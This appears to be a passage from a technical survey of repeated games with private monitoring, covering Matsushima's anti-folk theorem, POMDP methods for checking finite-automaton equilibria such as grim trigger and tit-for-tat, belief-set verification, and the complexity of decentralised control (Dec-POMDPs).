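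*Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) derives the general condition for the pure form of grim trigger to be an equilibrium. Let π be the probability that the other player is still cooperating at which a player is indifferent between continuing with grim trigger and defecting forever. Let ε be the probability that a particular player receives a wrong signal and the other a correct one, and let ξ be the probability that both signals are wrong. After a bad signal in period 1, a player believes the other is still cooperating with probability ε/(ε + ξ), which must be no higher than π. After a long run of good signals, this belief approaches (1 − 3ε − 2ξ)/(1 − 2ε − 2ξ), which must be higher than π.

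When the errors are independent, ε is 0.09 and ξ is 0.01, and a player who knows what the other did learns nothing from its own signal about what the other saw. The indifference point π would have to be at least 0.9 and also below 0.8875, which is impossible. If each player's error rate stays at 0.1 but the errors usually occur together, with ε = 0.03 and ξ = 0.07, a player who sees a bad signal thinks it 70 per cent likely that the other has seen one too. π then has to lie between 0.3 and about 0.96. At δ = 0.8 it is about 0.48, so grim trigger is an equilibrium. Private signals can therefore coordinate a punishment when they are sufficiently correlated.

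The failure can also occur when the stage game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, has more than one equilibrium. Bhaskar and van Damme consider two traders who exchange fruit twice. Each can send good fruit, send cheap low-quality fruit or refuse to trade, and good fruit has a small chance of spoiling on the way. In a single exchange, both sending low-quality fruit is an equilibrium, and both refusing to trade is a worse one. The traders can therefore use the second exchange as a credible reward or punishment.

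If both traders can see all the fruit that arrives, they can send good fruit in the first round. In the second round, they trade low-quality fruit if everything arrived good and refuse to trade otherwise. The loss from mistaken punishments disappears as spoilage becomes rare. If each trader sees only the fruit it receives and spoilage is independent, no pure-strategy equilibrium has both sending good fruit in the first round, however rare spoilage is. In such an equilibrium, a trader who received bad fruit would know it had spoiled on the way. The other trader would probably have received good fruit and expect to trade again, so refusing would only waste a profitable exchange.

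### Matsushima's anti-folk theorem

Matsushima (1991), in *On the theory of repeated games with private information. I*, turned this reasoning into a result about infinitely repeated games with discounting. As Bhaskar and van Damme state it, the result has three conditions:

- The players use pure strategies.
- Their private signals are independent given the actions.
- No player lets its actions vary with its signals unless it has a strict incentive to do so.

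In every Nash equilibrium that meets these conditions, the players play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every period. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players always defect.

The argument proceeds one period at a time. Since strategies are pure, every player knows what the others did in the first period if they followed the equilibrium. Since signals are independent, a player learns nothing from its own signal about what the others saw, so the same continuation strategies are optimal after every signal. By the condition on strict incentives, the player's later behaviour does not depend on that first signal. The same holds for everyone, so a deviation in the first period does not affect how the others behave later. First-period actions must therefore be best replies within the stage game. Every player now also knows what the others will do in the second period, so the same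 argument applies to that period and to each one after it.

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the monitoring, so the conclusion holds even if errors are extremely rare. With perfect monitoring and δ of at least 1/2, grim trigger sustains cooperation in the same prisoner's dilemma, but an arbitrarily small amount of independent noise removes all cooperative equilibria of the kind Matsushima considered.

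Descriptions of the result differ in scope. Matsushima's abstract presents an example in which repeating the one-shot equilibrium is the only "reasonable" pure-strategy equilibrium. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, describes a general result about any pure-strategy equilibrium, without mentioning strict incentives. But the theorem rules out only cooperation in which players respond to their signals because they strictly prefer to. A player who is indifferent between two actions can choose one after a good signal and the other after a bad one, which may give the others a reason to cooperate.

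Bhaskar and van Damme question the plausibility of equilibria based on indifference. Some of them disappear as soon as players are slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs, since a player will then almost always strictly prefer one action and take it after either signal. Barton (2026) turns this objection into a theorem in *(Ab)using Indifference*, which shows that players whose preferences have any realistic degree of privacy cannot condition their strategies on private information that does not affect their payoffs. It follows that in repeated games with both public signals and conditionally independent private ones, every equilibrium without private randomisation is a PPE. When there are no public signals, public strategies can depend only on the date, which leads back to Matsushima's conclusion.

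Sekiguchi infers that any positive result for independent signals must involve mixed strategies. When players mix, a bad signal can be evidence about which plan the other player drew.

### Public signals and private randomisation

Pure strategies leave the recursion intact when all signals are public, because each has a public equivalent. Mailath and colleagues prove this for a game played twice in which every signal can follow every combination of actions. If first-period play in a sequential equilibrium is pure, some PPE has the same outcome.

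Their proof deals with the one case in which a player's own past action might still matter, which is after that player has deviated. Suppose player 1 secretly deviates in the first period. Whatever signal follows, player 1 still believes that the others acted as planned, because every signal is consistent with that. The others respond to the signal as they would have without the deviation. Player 1's best reply after that signal on the equilibrium path is therefore still best, and player 1 can use it regardless of its own past action. Replacing each player's strategy in this way produces a public equilibrium with the same outcome.

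The assumption about signals is necessary. In another example from the same paper, three players cooperate in the first period and then learn only how many of them did so. If one player defects, the other two know that someone did but not who. When player 3 defects, players 1 and 2 form different beliefs about who defected and so about what will happen next. Both then defect, although universal defection is not an equilibrium of the stage game. This threat deters player 3, and no PPE can reproduce it. Although the strategies are pure and the signal is public, the players disagree about the past after a signal that never occurs in equilibrium.

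Under private monitoring, pure strategies simplify the problem only to a limited extent. Mailath and Morris note that each player can again ignore their own past actions. With two signals, this reduces the number of histories that a plan must distinguish from 4ᵗ to 2ᵗ. The remaining histories are still private, because the other players have not seen the signals in them.

All four steps of the argument apply even when every signal is public, if players randomise and remember their own outcomes. Hidden actions then take the place of hidden signals.

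Part of the recursive structure survives on the equilibrium path. Mailath and colleagues show that in any Nash equilibrium of their two-period game, second-period play after each signal that can occur is a correlated equilibrium of the stage game. A player might take the same action after several private histories while holding a different belief about the others after each one. If the action is a best reply to each of those beliefs, it is also a best reply to their average.

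After a deviation, even this can fail. Mailath and colleagues give an example they call unwitting punishment, in which two players play a stage game twice. Player 1 has three actions and player 2 has four. The stage game has one correlated equilibrium, in which each player tosses a fair coin to choose between its first two actions and gets 3 on average. But in the first period of the repeated game, player 1 chooses its third action and player 2 tosses a coin to choose between its third and fourth. Both get 10, though player 1 could have got 11 by choosing its second action.

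The way the public signal works deters player 1 from deviating. If player 1 follows the plan, the signal's two values are equally likely whatever player 2 does. If player 1 deviates to its second action, the signal reveals player 2's action. In the second period, player 2 plays its second action after two of the four combinations of its own earlier action and the signal, and its first action after the other two. If player 1 has followed the plan, player 2 is equally likely to play either action, as the stage-game equilibrium requires. But if player 1 has deviated, only the first two combinations are possible, so player 2 is certain to play its second action. Player 1 can then get at most 1 instead of 3, and this loss outweighs the gain of 1 from deviating.

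Player 2 never learns that it has punished anyone. It still believes that player 1 is tossing a coin, and it best responds to that belief. In a PPE, play after each signal is a stage-game equilibrium even if someone has deviated, and the public method relies on this to compare the payoffs from obeying and deviating. Here the comparison depends on a continuation that is not an equilibrium of any kind, given what both players know between them. Almost any small change to the payoffs and signal probabilities together removes the equilibrium in this example, whereas the rock, paper, scissors equilibrium survives small changes to the signal probabilities.

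### Why payoffs cannot serve as the state

One could object that expected payoffs might stand in for private histories too. The public method replaced ever-longer histories with one continuation payoff for each player, and private histories also affect a player's decisions only through the payoffs that player expects.

The payoffs worked as a state because all the players knew them. Under grim trigger with private signals and δ = 0.9, player 1's expected payoff at the start of period 3 is about 0.35 after two good signals, 0.10 after a good and then a bad one, and 0.02 or less if the first signal was bad. Player 2 does not know which applies, so there is no pair of promised payoffs that both players know.

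Averaging over the histories would produce such a pair but lose information about incentives. Suppose an outsider advises two players who can choose only grim trigger or permanent defection, with the payoffs in the table for δ = 0.9. In one arrangement, the outsider makes a single draw, recommending grim trigger to both players with probability 0.43 and permanent defection to both otherwise. In the other, the outsider draws separately for each player, recommending grim trigger with probability 0.6 and permanent defection otherwise. If the players follow the advice, each has an expected payoff of about 0.17 in both arrangements.

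With the single draw, a player told to defect knows that the other will defect too. Defecting gives 0 and grim trigger −0.11, so the player follows the advice. With separate draws, the same player thinks the other will use grim trigger with probability 0.6. Defecting is then worth about 0.13 and grim trigger about 0.20, so the player ignores the advice. The two arrangements would give the same average payoffs if the players followed the advice, but they would follow it only with the single draw. To tell whether players will follow the advice, one needs the joint distribution of what they have been told or, in a repeated game, of what they have seen and done.

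The analysis must therefore track each player's payoff for every combination of the players' private situations, and the probability of each combination, instead of one continuation payoff per player. Kandori (2008) tracks the payoffs using what he calls reduced games. A reduced game has the same players and actions as the stage game, but its payoffs are the players' average payoffs from the current period on, given their current actions. If strategies depend only on the previous period's action and signal, these payoffs depend only on current actions. The prisoner's dilemma then requires eight numbers, two for each pair of actions, whereas the public method needs two. In general, the payoffs also depend on a variable for each player that summarises that player's private history.

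For strategies like grim trigger, these variables take few values, and only the probabilities change from one period to the next. Arbitrary strategies may require the full private history. Two players, each with two actions and two signals, have 16ᵗ combinations of private histories after t periods, or more than a million after five.

A recursion may still exist if the state can be arbitrarily complicated, and *Recursive structure and equilibria in games with private monitoring* claims that one does. Sugaya and Wolitzky claim only that the set of equilibrium payoffs has no tractable recursive structure when signals or strategies are private.

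## Checking whether a given strategy profile is an equilibrium

The most basic task in a game with private strategies is to check whether any player could gain by departing from a proposed strategy profile. For a perfect public equilibrium (PPE), this means solving one small static game for each state. Under private monitoring, theorists long thought the task nearly hopeless. In a 2008 draft, Phelan and Skrzypacz asked whether tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in a simple partnership game, and reported that the answer in the literature was "no one knows".

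As in the public case, it is enough to check that no player gains by deviating once and then returning to the strategy. This is difficult to check because it must hold at every belief a private history can produce.

### The opponent as a hidden state

Checking for equilibrium becomes manageable if the strategies are finite automata. Each automaton has a finite number of states, a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the latest signal. Tit-for-tat has the same cooperating and punishing states as grim trigger, but the player moves to the cooperating state after every good signal and to the punishing state after every bad one.

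If player 2 follows a known automaton, the automaton's current state captures everything in the past that affects player 2's future behaviour. Player 1 therefore needs a belief only about which of a few states player 2 is in, not about the million histories player 2 could have after ten periods.

Player 1 therefore faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a decision problem in which the state changes partly by chance and partly because of the decision-maker's actions, and the decision-maker sees only noisy signals of it. Let b(θ) be the probability that player 1 assigns to player 2 being in state θ. If player 1 takes action a and sees signal y, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

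b′(θ′) = Σ b(θ)p(y, θ′|a, θ) / Σ b(θ)p(y|a, θ),

where both sums run over θ, and p(y, θ′|a, θ) is the probability that player 1 sees y and player 2 moves to θ′. The best payoff player 1 can get from belief b satisfies

V(b) = max over a of [(1 − δ) Σ b(θ)u(a, f(θ)) + δ Σ p(y|a, b)V(b′)],

where f(θ) is player 2's action in state θ, and the second sum runs over signals. This is Bellman's equation with a belief as the state. The maximum covers every strategy that player 1 could use, including those too complicated for any finite automaton.

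The equation is still workable even though a belief can take infinitely many values. The payoff from any fixed plan is the average of its payoffs against each of player 2's states, weighted by the belief b, so with two states it is a straight line in b. V is the value of the highest of these lines at each belief. Comparing a few of the lines can be enough to show that an automaton is a best reply.

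Kandori and Obara proposed this use of POMDPs in a 2010 manuscript. Their automata describe only what players do while they follow the equilibrium. A player who has deviated may do whatever is best given its belief, which could require infinitely many states. The automata don't have to include that behaviour, because the other players never detect the deviation. Every combination of signals is possible after every action, so they keep believing that everyone is following the automata.

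### Grim trigger with an uncertain start

Qiu (2015), in *The Complexity of Verifying Finite State Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, reworks an example from that manuscript. The prisoner's dilemma has its usual payoffs, δ is 0.9, and each player's signal is wrong with probability 1/6, independently of the other's. Player 2 follows grim trigger. Converted to per-period averages, player 1's payoffs from three plans are:

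| Player 1's plan | Player 2 is cooperating | Player 2 is punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow grim trigger from the cooperating state | 0.306 | −0.118 |
| Defect forever | 0.235 | 0 |
| Cooperate, ignore the next signal, then follow grim trigger | 0.312 | −0.206 |

Let b be the probability that player 2 is still cooperating. Following grim trigger is better than defecting forever if b is above 0.625, and better than ignoring the next signal if b is below 0.9375. A player certain that the other is cooperating would therefore ignore a bad signal, as in the earlier example.

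Now suppose a device chooses the starting states and tells each player only that player's own. Both players start in the cooperating state with probability 3/5 and both in the punishing state with probability 1/5. Otherwise they start in different states, and each player is equally likely to be the one cooperating. By Bayes' rule, a player who starts in the cooperating state believes the other does too with probability 6/7, or about 0.86.

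If this player cooperates and sees a bad signal, the update formula gives

b′ = (6/7 × 1/6 × 5/6)/(6/7 × 1/6 + 1/7 × 5/6) = 0.45.

The last factor in the numerator is the probability that player 2 saw a good signal and therefore keeps cooperating. The new belief is below 0.625, so the player now prefers to punish. After a good signal, the same calculation gives 0.81, and the player prefers to go on cooperating. In the value equation, cooperating today is worth

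0.1 × (6/7 − 1/7) + 0.9 × (0.738 × 0.224 + 0.262 × 0.107) = 0.245,

where 0.738 and 0.262 are the probabilities of a good and a bad signal, and 0.224 and 0.107 are the payoffs expected after them. Defecting today is worth 0.202.

From any belief between 0 and 0.9375, every action and signal leads to another belief in that range, so it is enough to check the beliefs in the range rather than every later history. At each of these beliefs, no other choice of an action today and a state to enter after each signal does better than grim trigger with the switch at 0.625. A player told to punish starts with a belief of 1/3, which is on the correct side of the switch. Grim trigger with this starting device is therefore an equilibrium.

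Grim trigger can stop being an equilibrium when signals become more accurate. If the error rate falls to 0.1, a player ignores a bad signal whenever they believe the other player is still cooperating with probability above about 0.87. A run of good signals raises this belief towards 0.8875, whatever it was at the start, so no starting device makes grim trigger an equilibrium at δ = 0.9 unless both players start by punishing.

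### A program that checks automata

Iwasaki, Joe and colleagues (2012), in *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, turned the approach into a program for symmetric two-player games. The user enters the discount factor, the payoff table, the probabilities of all signal combinations and an automaton. The program then works in three steps:

1. It solves a set of linear equations for the payoff when both players follow the automaton.
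2. It uses a standard POMDP solver to find the best payoff one player can get when the other follows the automaton.
3. It compares the two payoffs, assuming that both players know the starting state. If they are equal, the automaton is an equilibrium.

Rounding errors can hide a small difference, so the program also checks that the solver's optimal plan agrees with the automaton wherever play can reach. Standard solvers are built for problems in which an observation depends on the state after the move, but in a repeated game it depends on the state before it. The program therefore treats each pair of successive states as a single state.

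Iwasaki and colleagues applied the program to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, 2, −1 and 0 and δ = 0.9. Let p be the probability that both signals are correct and q the probability that only one particular player's signal is wrong. Both signals are wrong with probability 1 − p − 2q. When q is small, errors usually occur together.

Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium when signals are nearly perfect. After one error, the players take turns defecting, and either would do better by ending the cycle. In the long run, they both cooperate in only a quarter of periods. A more forgiving rule, often called Pavlov, returns to cooperation after one period of mutual defection. It is not an equilibrium either, because a defector gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in the next period, so a player who discounts the future at all prefers to defect.

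The main strategy the program found was two-period mutual punishment. A player cooperates until it sees a bad signal, then defects until it has seen two bad signals in a row, and then cooperates again. Requiring bad signals before cooperating again helps the players return to cooperation together. Suppose only player 1 sees a false bad signal, and all later signals are correct. In the next period, player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. Player 2 then sees a bad signal and starts punishing, while player 1 sees a good signal and restarts its count. Both defect for the next two periods, see two bad signals, and resume cooperation at the same time.

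When q is close to 0, this automaton is an equilibrium for p from 0.82 up to almost 1. At q = 0.04 the range narrows to between 0.86 and 0.91, and for larger q there is no equilibrium of this kind. Grim trigger is an equilibrium over a wider range overall, but its payoffs are much lower. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, it yields about 5.31 in total, or 0.53 per period, compared with about 0.83 per period for two-period mutual punishment and 1 for uninterrupted cooperation.

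To see whether any other simple automaton does better, the researchers checked all those with at most three states. With two actions and two signals, there are 2³ × 3⁶ = 5,832 of them. Eleven, not counting duplicates, were equilibria over a reasonably wide range of signal probabilities. The two-page conference version of *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2012) reports that two-period mutual punishment was the only one of the eleven more efficient than grim trigger. The search did not cover randomised strategies, pairs of different automata or automata with more than three states, so a better equilibrium may exist among those.

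### Checking sets of beliefs

Phelan and Skrzypacz work out which beliefs a player could hold in each state of its own automaton, rather than solving for the best reply. They start with a set of beliefs for each state and apply Bayes' rule for every action and signal. They then group the new beliefs by the state the player moves into and add all weighted averages of the beliefs in each group. If the players' automata can eventually reach every combination of states from every other, repeating this step makes the sets converge to the same limit whatever the starting sets.

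Only the extreme points of these sets of beliefs need checking, because the gain from a one-period deviation is linear in the belief. If the gain is not positive at the extreme points, it is not positive anywhere between them. The extreme points of each new set come from the extreme points of the previous sets, so a computer can track a few numbers instead of infinitely many histories.

In the paper's main example, a joint project succeeds with probability 0.9 if both partners cooperate, 0.55 if one does and 0.3 if neither does. Each partner privately observes the outcome and gets it wrong with probability 0.025, independently of the other. A partner receives a payoff of 1 after observing success, and cooperating reduces that partner's payoff by 0.4. The discount factor δ is 0.9, and both partners use tit-for-tat.

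Suppose we start by allowing every belief from 0 to 1. After one round of updating, a partner who has observed success must put the probability that the other is in the cooperating state between 0.921 and 0.972. For a partner who has observed failure, the range is 0.035 to 0.203. Further rounds narrow these ranges only slightly, to 0.923–0.972 and 0.036–0.189. Tit-for-tat passes the test at all four end points, so it is an equilibrium for some starting conditions. At an error rate of 0.04, it is not an equilibrium for any starting conditions.

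To check whether a particular starting distribution over the players' states gives an equilibrium, Phelan and Skrzypacz start with the beliefs it creates and add every belief that can follow from them. They also prove that if any starting distribution gives an equilibrium, so does a long-run distribution of the players' states. The players then begin as if the game had been running for a long time, without learning what happened in it.

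Tit-for-tat can fail to be an equilibrium even when the starting conditions seem favourable. If the cost of cooperating falls from 0.4 to 0.357, it is still an equilibrium when play starts from the long-run distribution, but not when both partners are certain to begin by cooperating. With that certain start, a partner who observes failure in the first period believes with probability 0.203 that the other will cooperate, which is just too high for punishing to be optimal. If the partner had initially expected cooperation with probability 0.964 instead of 1, that belief would fall to 0.185 after a failure, and the partner would be willing to punish.

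The method also shows why some familiar forms of collusion depend on public information. Suppose two firms set prices secretly and there are usually five customers in total, but each firm sees only how many it serves itself. In one profile, the firms take turns undercutting each other slightly, so each wins most of the customers every other period. This is an equilibrium if the total is always five, but Phelan and Skrzypacz find that no starting conditions support it under private monitoring. If a firm repeatedly takes the same action and sees the same number of customers, it ends up with the same belief wherever it started. But the state of its automaton can still depend on where it started, so the firm would have to find two different prices optimal under the same belief.

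Price wars can survive private monitoring, but longer ones may be extremely fragile. If production costs 1 per unit, a one-period price war can support high prices even if the number of customers is not five 4 per cent of the time, provided the starting states are random and correlated. If production costs nothing, one period is too short to deter undercutting. A two-period price war can deter it, but only if the number differs from five less than four times in ten million, assuming each customer chooses the more expensive firm with probability 0.1.

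The two-period price war fails the check because of what firms believe after they deviate from the strategy's prices. Phelan and Skrzypacz's method requires the automaton to prescribe optimal behaviour even after a firm's own deviation, so an automaton with the same equilibrium path but different instructions after such deviations might pass. Kandori and Obara's approach avoids this problem by letting a player who has deviated choose whatever is best.

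### How hard verification is

These examples take seconds on a computer, but the work can grow quickly. With k players whose automata each have m states, a player's belief covers mᵏ⁻¹ combinations of the others' states. For ten players with two states each, that is 512.

The algorithm finds the beliefs at which no one-period change to the automaton is profitable, then checks that updating never leads out of that region and that the starting beliefs lie inside it. It rejects any profile for which updating can lead out of the region. This is stricter than necessary, because a smaller set of beliefs inside the region may pass. Qiu studied how the algorithm's running time grows. Finding all the corners of the region takes time exponential in the number of states of the other players' automata.

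Qiu also argues that the problem is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Here, the proof is the belief region. But the time bound treats the region's number of corners as given, and that number can be exponential, so the argument does not establish that a short enough proof always exists. Qiu leaves open whether the problem is NP-complete, meaning among the hardest in NP.

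An upper bound on one algorithm's running time leaves open whether a faster algorithm exists. For a related class of games with a finite horizon, *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) proves that checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. Checking a subgame perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, meaning it can be done with a polynomial amount of memory, so it may be easier even though subgame perfection is the stricter concept.

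With an infinite horizon, a POMDP solver may also fail to converge, and the optimal plan may not be a finite automaton. Iwasaki and colleagues' program then stops with an approximate solution and checks it further. Because players discount the future, a deviation that is profitable at the start remains profitable if the player returns to the automaton after a long enough time. Searching longer and longer deviations will therefore eventually find a profitable one if it exists, but cannot prove that none exists.

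### One profile at a time

*Advances in the Theory of Incentives*, an entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants, describes the POMDP approach as an answer to the long-standing problem of finding a general method to identify equilibria under private monitoring. The approach applies to any stage game and signals with finitely many actions and outcomes, but someone must first propose the automata to be checked.

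Dynamic programming works here because the opponent's strategy is fixed. That strategy determines which hidden states exist, how they change and what each signal implies about them. If the opponent uses a different automaton, the player faces a new decision problem with different beliefs and a different value function. The recursive method for public strategies finds every perfect public equilibrium (PPE) payoff without starting from a proposed strategy profile.

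Checking automata one by one cannot replace the lost recursive structure. Even if both players use the same automaton, the prisoner's dilemma with two signals has about a million automata with four states to check, and 312.5 million with five. No known limit on the number of states guarantees that a search will find every equilibrium payoff. Rejecting an automaton also does not rule out its payoff, because a different pair of strategies may achieve the same payoff in equilibrium.

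## Describing or computing the whole set of equilibria

In *Recursive structure and equilibria in games with private monitoring* (2003), Massimiliano Amarante represented a game with private monitoring as a sequence of static games with incomplete information, and used the sequence to characterise the set of equilibrium payoffs recursively. Amarante disputed the claim, which game theorists often make, that such games have no recursive structure.

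### A recursion whose state keeps growing

In a static game with incomplete information, each player has some private information, called a type, and knows only how likely the others' types are. In a repeated game, private histories can serve as the types. For example, after both players cooperate in the first period of a prisoner's dilemma, each player's type is the signal they saw, good or bad. A strategy for the second period assigns an action to each type, and the payoffs include the value of later play. The actions and new signals then determine the types for the third period.

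If the players can also randomise, a type has to include the player's own actions too, and the number of combinations of types grows 16-fold every period.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2014), in *On the Equilibrium Payoff Set in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, accept that this is a recursive characterisation but object that its state space is the set of histories, which grows over time. Using complete histories as states loses the usual advantage of dynamic programming, which is that the state discards most of the past. The static games also change from one period to the next, so no equation corresponds to the public method's E = B(E).

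Making the state space constant would not be enough. If we numbered all possible private histories and took the state to be a joint distribution over pairs of these numbers, the state space would be the same in every period, but describing a single state could take infinitely many probabilities. With public strategies and two players, two payoffs are enough to describe a state.

Some recursions therefore do exist, but none is known that works on a small, fixed state, such as a list of payoffs, and yields all the equilibria for a given private monitoring structure. Sugaya and Wolitzky call it "a major question" whether any tractable recursion of this kind exists, and say that they make no progress towards answering it. They distinguish it from the recursion Phelan and Skrzypacz use to check a single finite-state profile, which works on beliefs instead of payoffs. For two-player games that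 meet a simple condition, *Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2017) gives a recursion on payoffs, but it produces only an upper bound on the equilibrium payoff set.

### Agents with one goal and different information

Computer scientists study a related problem, decentralised control, and know more there about whether a large state can be avoided. Several agents, such as rovers on Mars that have to meet or controllers in different parts of a power grid, share one objective, but each makes its own observations and chooses its own actions. They can agree on a complete plan beforehand, and because they share an objective, none has a reason to depart from it. The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a multi-agent version of the POMDP used above to check automata.

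The monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a one-step example. A victim is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. Two rescuers each receive a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, and each then enters a door. They score 10 if both find the victim and −10 if both enter the empty room, and they incur a penalty if they split up.

With a penalty of 2, both rescuers do best by following their signals, which yields 5.36 on average. With a penalty of 20, following the signals yields −0.4, and they do better by ignoring the signals and agreeing on a door in advance, which yields 0. Someone who saw both signals and directed both rescuers could get 6 with either penalty.

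A rescuer who receives a "left" signal thinks it 80 per cent likely that the victim is on the left, whatever the penalty. To choose a door, the rescuer must also predict what the other rescuer will do after a signal the first has not seen. A single agent can summarise its past in a belief about the external state, but when there are several agents, each generally needs a joint belief about the state and the others' histories.

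### The jump in complexity

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) examines how hard it is to decide whether some joint plan achieves at least a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. The paper assumes that the horizon is smaller than the number of states.

| Who decides | What they observe | Complexity of the finite-horizon problem |
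|---|---|---|
| One agent | The state itself | P-complete, so polynomial time is enough |
| One agent | Noisy signals of the state | PSPACE-complete, so polynomial memory is enough; known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case |
| Two or more agents | Different signals | NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists |

NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time exponential in the length of the problem's description. The NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the result for several agents does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists also believe that NEXP is larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If so, decentralised control takes more than exponential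 time in the worst case.

A joint plan must give every agent an action after every sequence of observations, so it is exponentially long. The problem is in NEXP because such a plan can be written down and evaluated in exponential time. With two actions, two possible observations and three steps, each agent has seven decision points and 2⁷ = 128 deterministic plans, so two agents have 16,384 pairs of plans. A fourth step raises this to more than a billion pairs.

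To show that no other problem in NEXP is harder, Bernstein and colleagues used a puzzle about covering a square board with tiles. Rules specify which tile belongs in one corner and which types of tile may lie side by side or one above the other, and the puzzle is to decide whether any covering obeys them. It is NEXP-complete because a short description can specify an enormous board. Ten binary digits are enough for a board with 1,024 squares on each side, or more than a million in total.

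The proof turns the puzzle into a control problem for two agents. Chance selects two squares, one binary digit at a time, and each agent sees one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The external state records only how the squares are related, such as whether they are the same or adjacent. The agents get 0 if their answers follow the rules and −1 otherwise.

Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so to be sure of getting 0, they must both answer from the same legal covering of the entire board. They can therefore achieve an expected reward of 0 only if such a covering exists. The problem is as hard as the puzzle because the agents' information is separate. A single agent who saw both squares could name two tiles that fit together without working out the rest of the board.

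In a fuller paper with the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that two agents are enough for NEXP-hardness even if their combined observations always reveal the state. The earlier proof needed three agents.

With an infinite horizon, the decentralised problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. This is already true of its special case with a single agent who receives noisy signals. The finite-horizon results show the effect of dividing the information among agents.

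Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, cite a result that even approximating the best plan remains in NEXP. They also found that letting the agents send messages, possibly at a cost, did not change the worst-case complexity of any of the several special classes of problems they examined. Restricting the problem itself helps more. For example, if each agent affects and observes only its own part of the world and the shared reward is a sum of separate rewards, the problem splits into independent single-agent problems. They found polynomial-time algorithms for some less extreme cases in which the agents have to reach a goal.

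### Two exact reformulations

Despite these results, decentralised control does have exact recursions. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives one, using an imaginary coordinator that sees only the information that all the agents share. Good actions also depend on private information, so the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule that turns the agent's private information into an action.

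In an example with two agents, both see a common binary signal, and each also sees a private binary signal and chooses between two actions. Each agent has 16 possible strategies, so a direct search has to compare 256 pairs. The coordinator sees the common signal before choosing prescriptions. For each of the signal's two values, each agent has four possible prescriptions, which gives 16 pairs, so there are only 32 pairs to compare in total.

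The coordinator does not have to exist, because every agent knows the common information and the agreed plan and can work out the prescriptions itself. Conversely, once the common information is fixed, any strategy reduces to a rule for using private information. The original problem and the coordinator's problem therefore have the same best value.

The coordinator faces a single-agent POMDP, in which the hidden state consists of the external state and everybody's private information. Let μ be the coordinator's belief about all of this, γ a list of prescriptions and r the current reward. With discounting and payoffs expressed as per-period averages,

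V(μ) = max over γ of E[(1 − δ)r + δV(μ′)],

where μ′ is the belief after the agents have acted and shared some of what they know. This is Bellman's equation again, but the belief now covers private histories, and a decision is a set of functions instead of a set of actions.

*Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists earlier variants of the method, including some for agents who share information after a delay or at regular intervals. In those cases each agent holds only a limited amount of private information, and the same equation applies in every period. If the agents share their actions but never their observations, each agent's private record grows without limit, and Nayyar and colleagues exclude this case from their infinite-horizon result. They warn more generally that an expanding state space requires more computation and makes it conceptually difficult to move from a finite to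 an infinite horizon. Sugaya and Wolitzky object to Amarante's recursion for much the same reason.

In a repeated game with purely private monitoring, the players observe no actions or signals in common. In the second period of the prisoner's dilemma, a player with four private histories has 2⁴ = 16 deterministic prescriptions, each assigning one of two actions to every history. In the third period, a player has 16 histories and 65,536 prescriptions, so the two players have more than four billion possible pairs of prescriptions in that period alone.

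The other reformulation applies even if the agents share nothing during play. A planner who fixes all the agents' rules in advance can calculate the joint probability of each external state and combination of private histories. This distribution is the occupancy state, which *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) credits to a 2016 paper by Dibangoye and colleagues. For the two rescuers, the occupancy state has eight entries once they have their signals. The probability that the victim is on the left and both signals are "left" is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the other seven are calculated in the same way.

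The current occupancy state and the rules for the next step fully determine the next occupancy state, because the distribution already includes all the chance events. One planner can therefore solve a random problem for several agents by searching for the best sequence of rules. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* shows that the planner can also choose the rules one agent at a time without losing the optimum. But an occupancy state needs an entry for every possible combination of histories, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps.

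The occupancy state is much smaller in some classes of problem. According to *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024), it reduces to the external state if everyone observes that state, and to an ordinary belief about that state if all actions and observations are public. The public case resembles a perfect public equilibrium, which can also be analyzed without tracking private histories.

Garrido-Merchán points out that a polynomial-time method for turning every decentralised problem into a single-agent POMDP of polynomial size would imply that PSPACE equals NEXP, which few complexity theorists expect. For decentralised control, there is strong evidence that a recursion exists but that no general recursion is small.

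### How far this carries over to repeated games

The hardness theorems concern problems with a changing external state, and a repeated game has none. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma cared only about the sum of their payoffs. Mutual cooperation yields a total of 2, and every other combination yields 1 or 0, so they should cooperate in every period and ignore their signals. Whenever players have the same payoffs, they can find the best combination of actions in the stage game and repeat it forever, and nobody can gain by deviating. The tiling proof doesn't apply to repeated games because it needs an external state to record how the two squares are related until the agents have answered. In a repeated game, payoffs and signal probabilities depend only on current actions.

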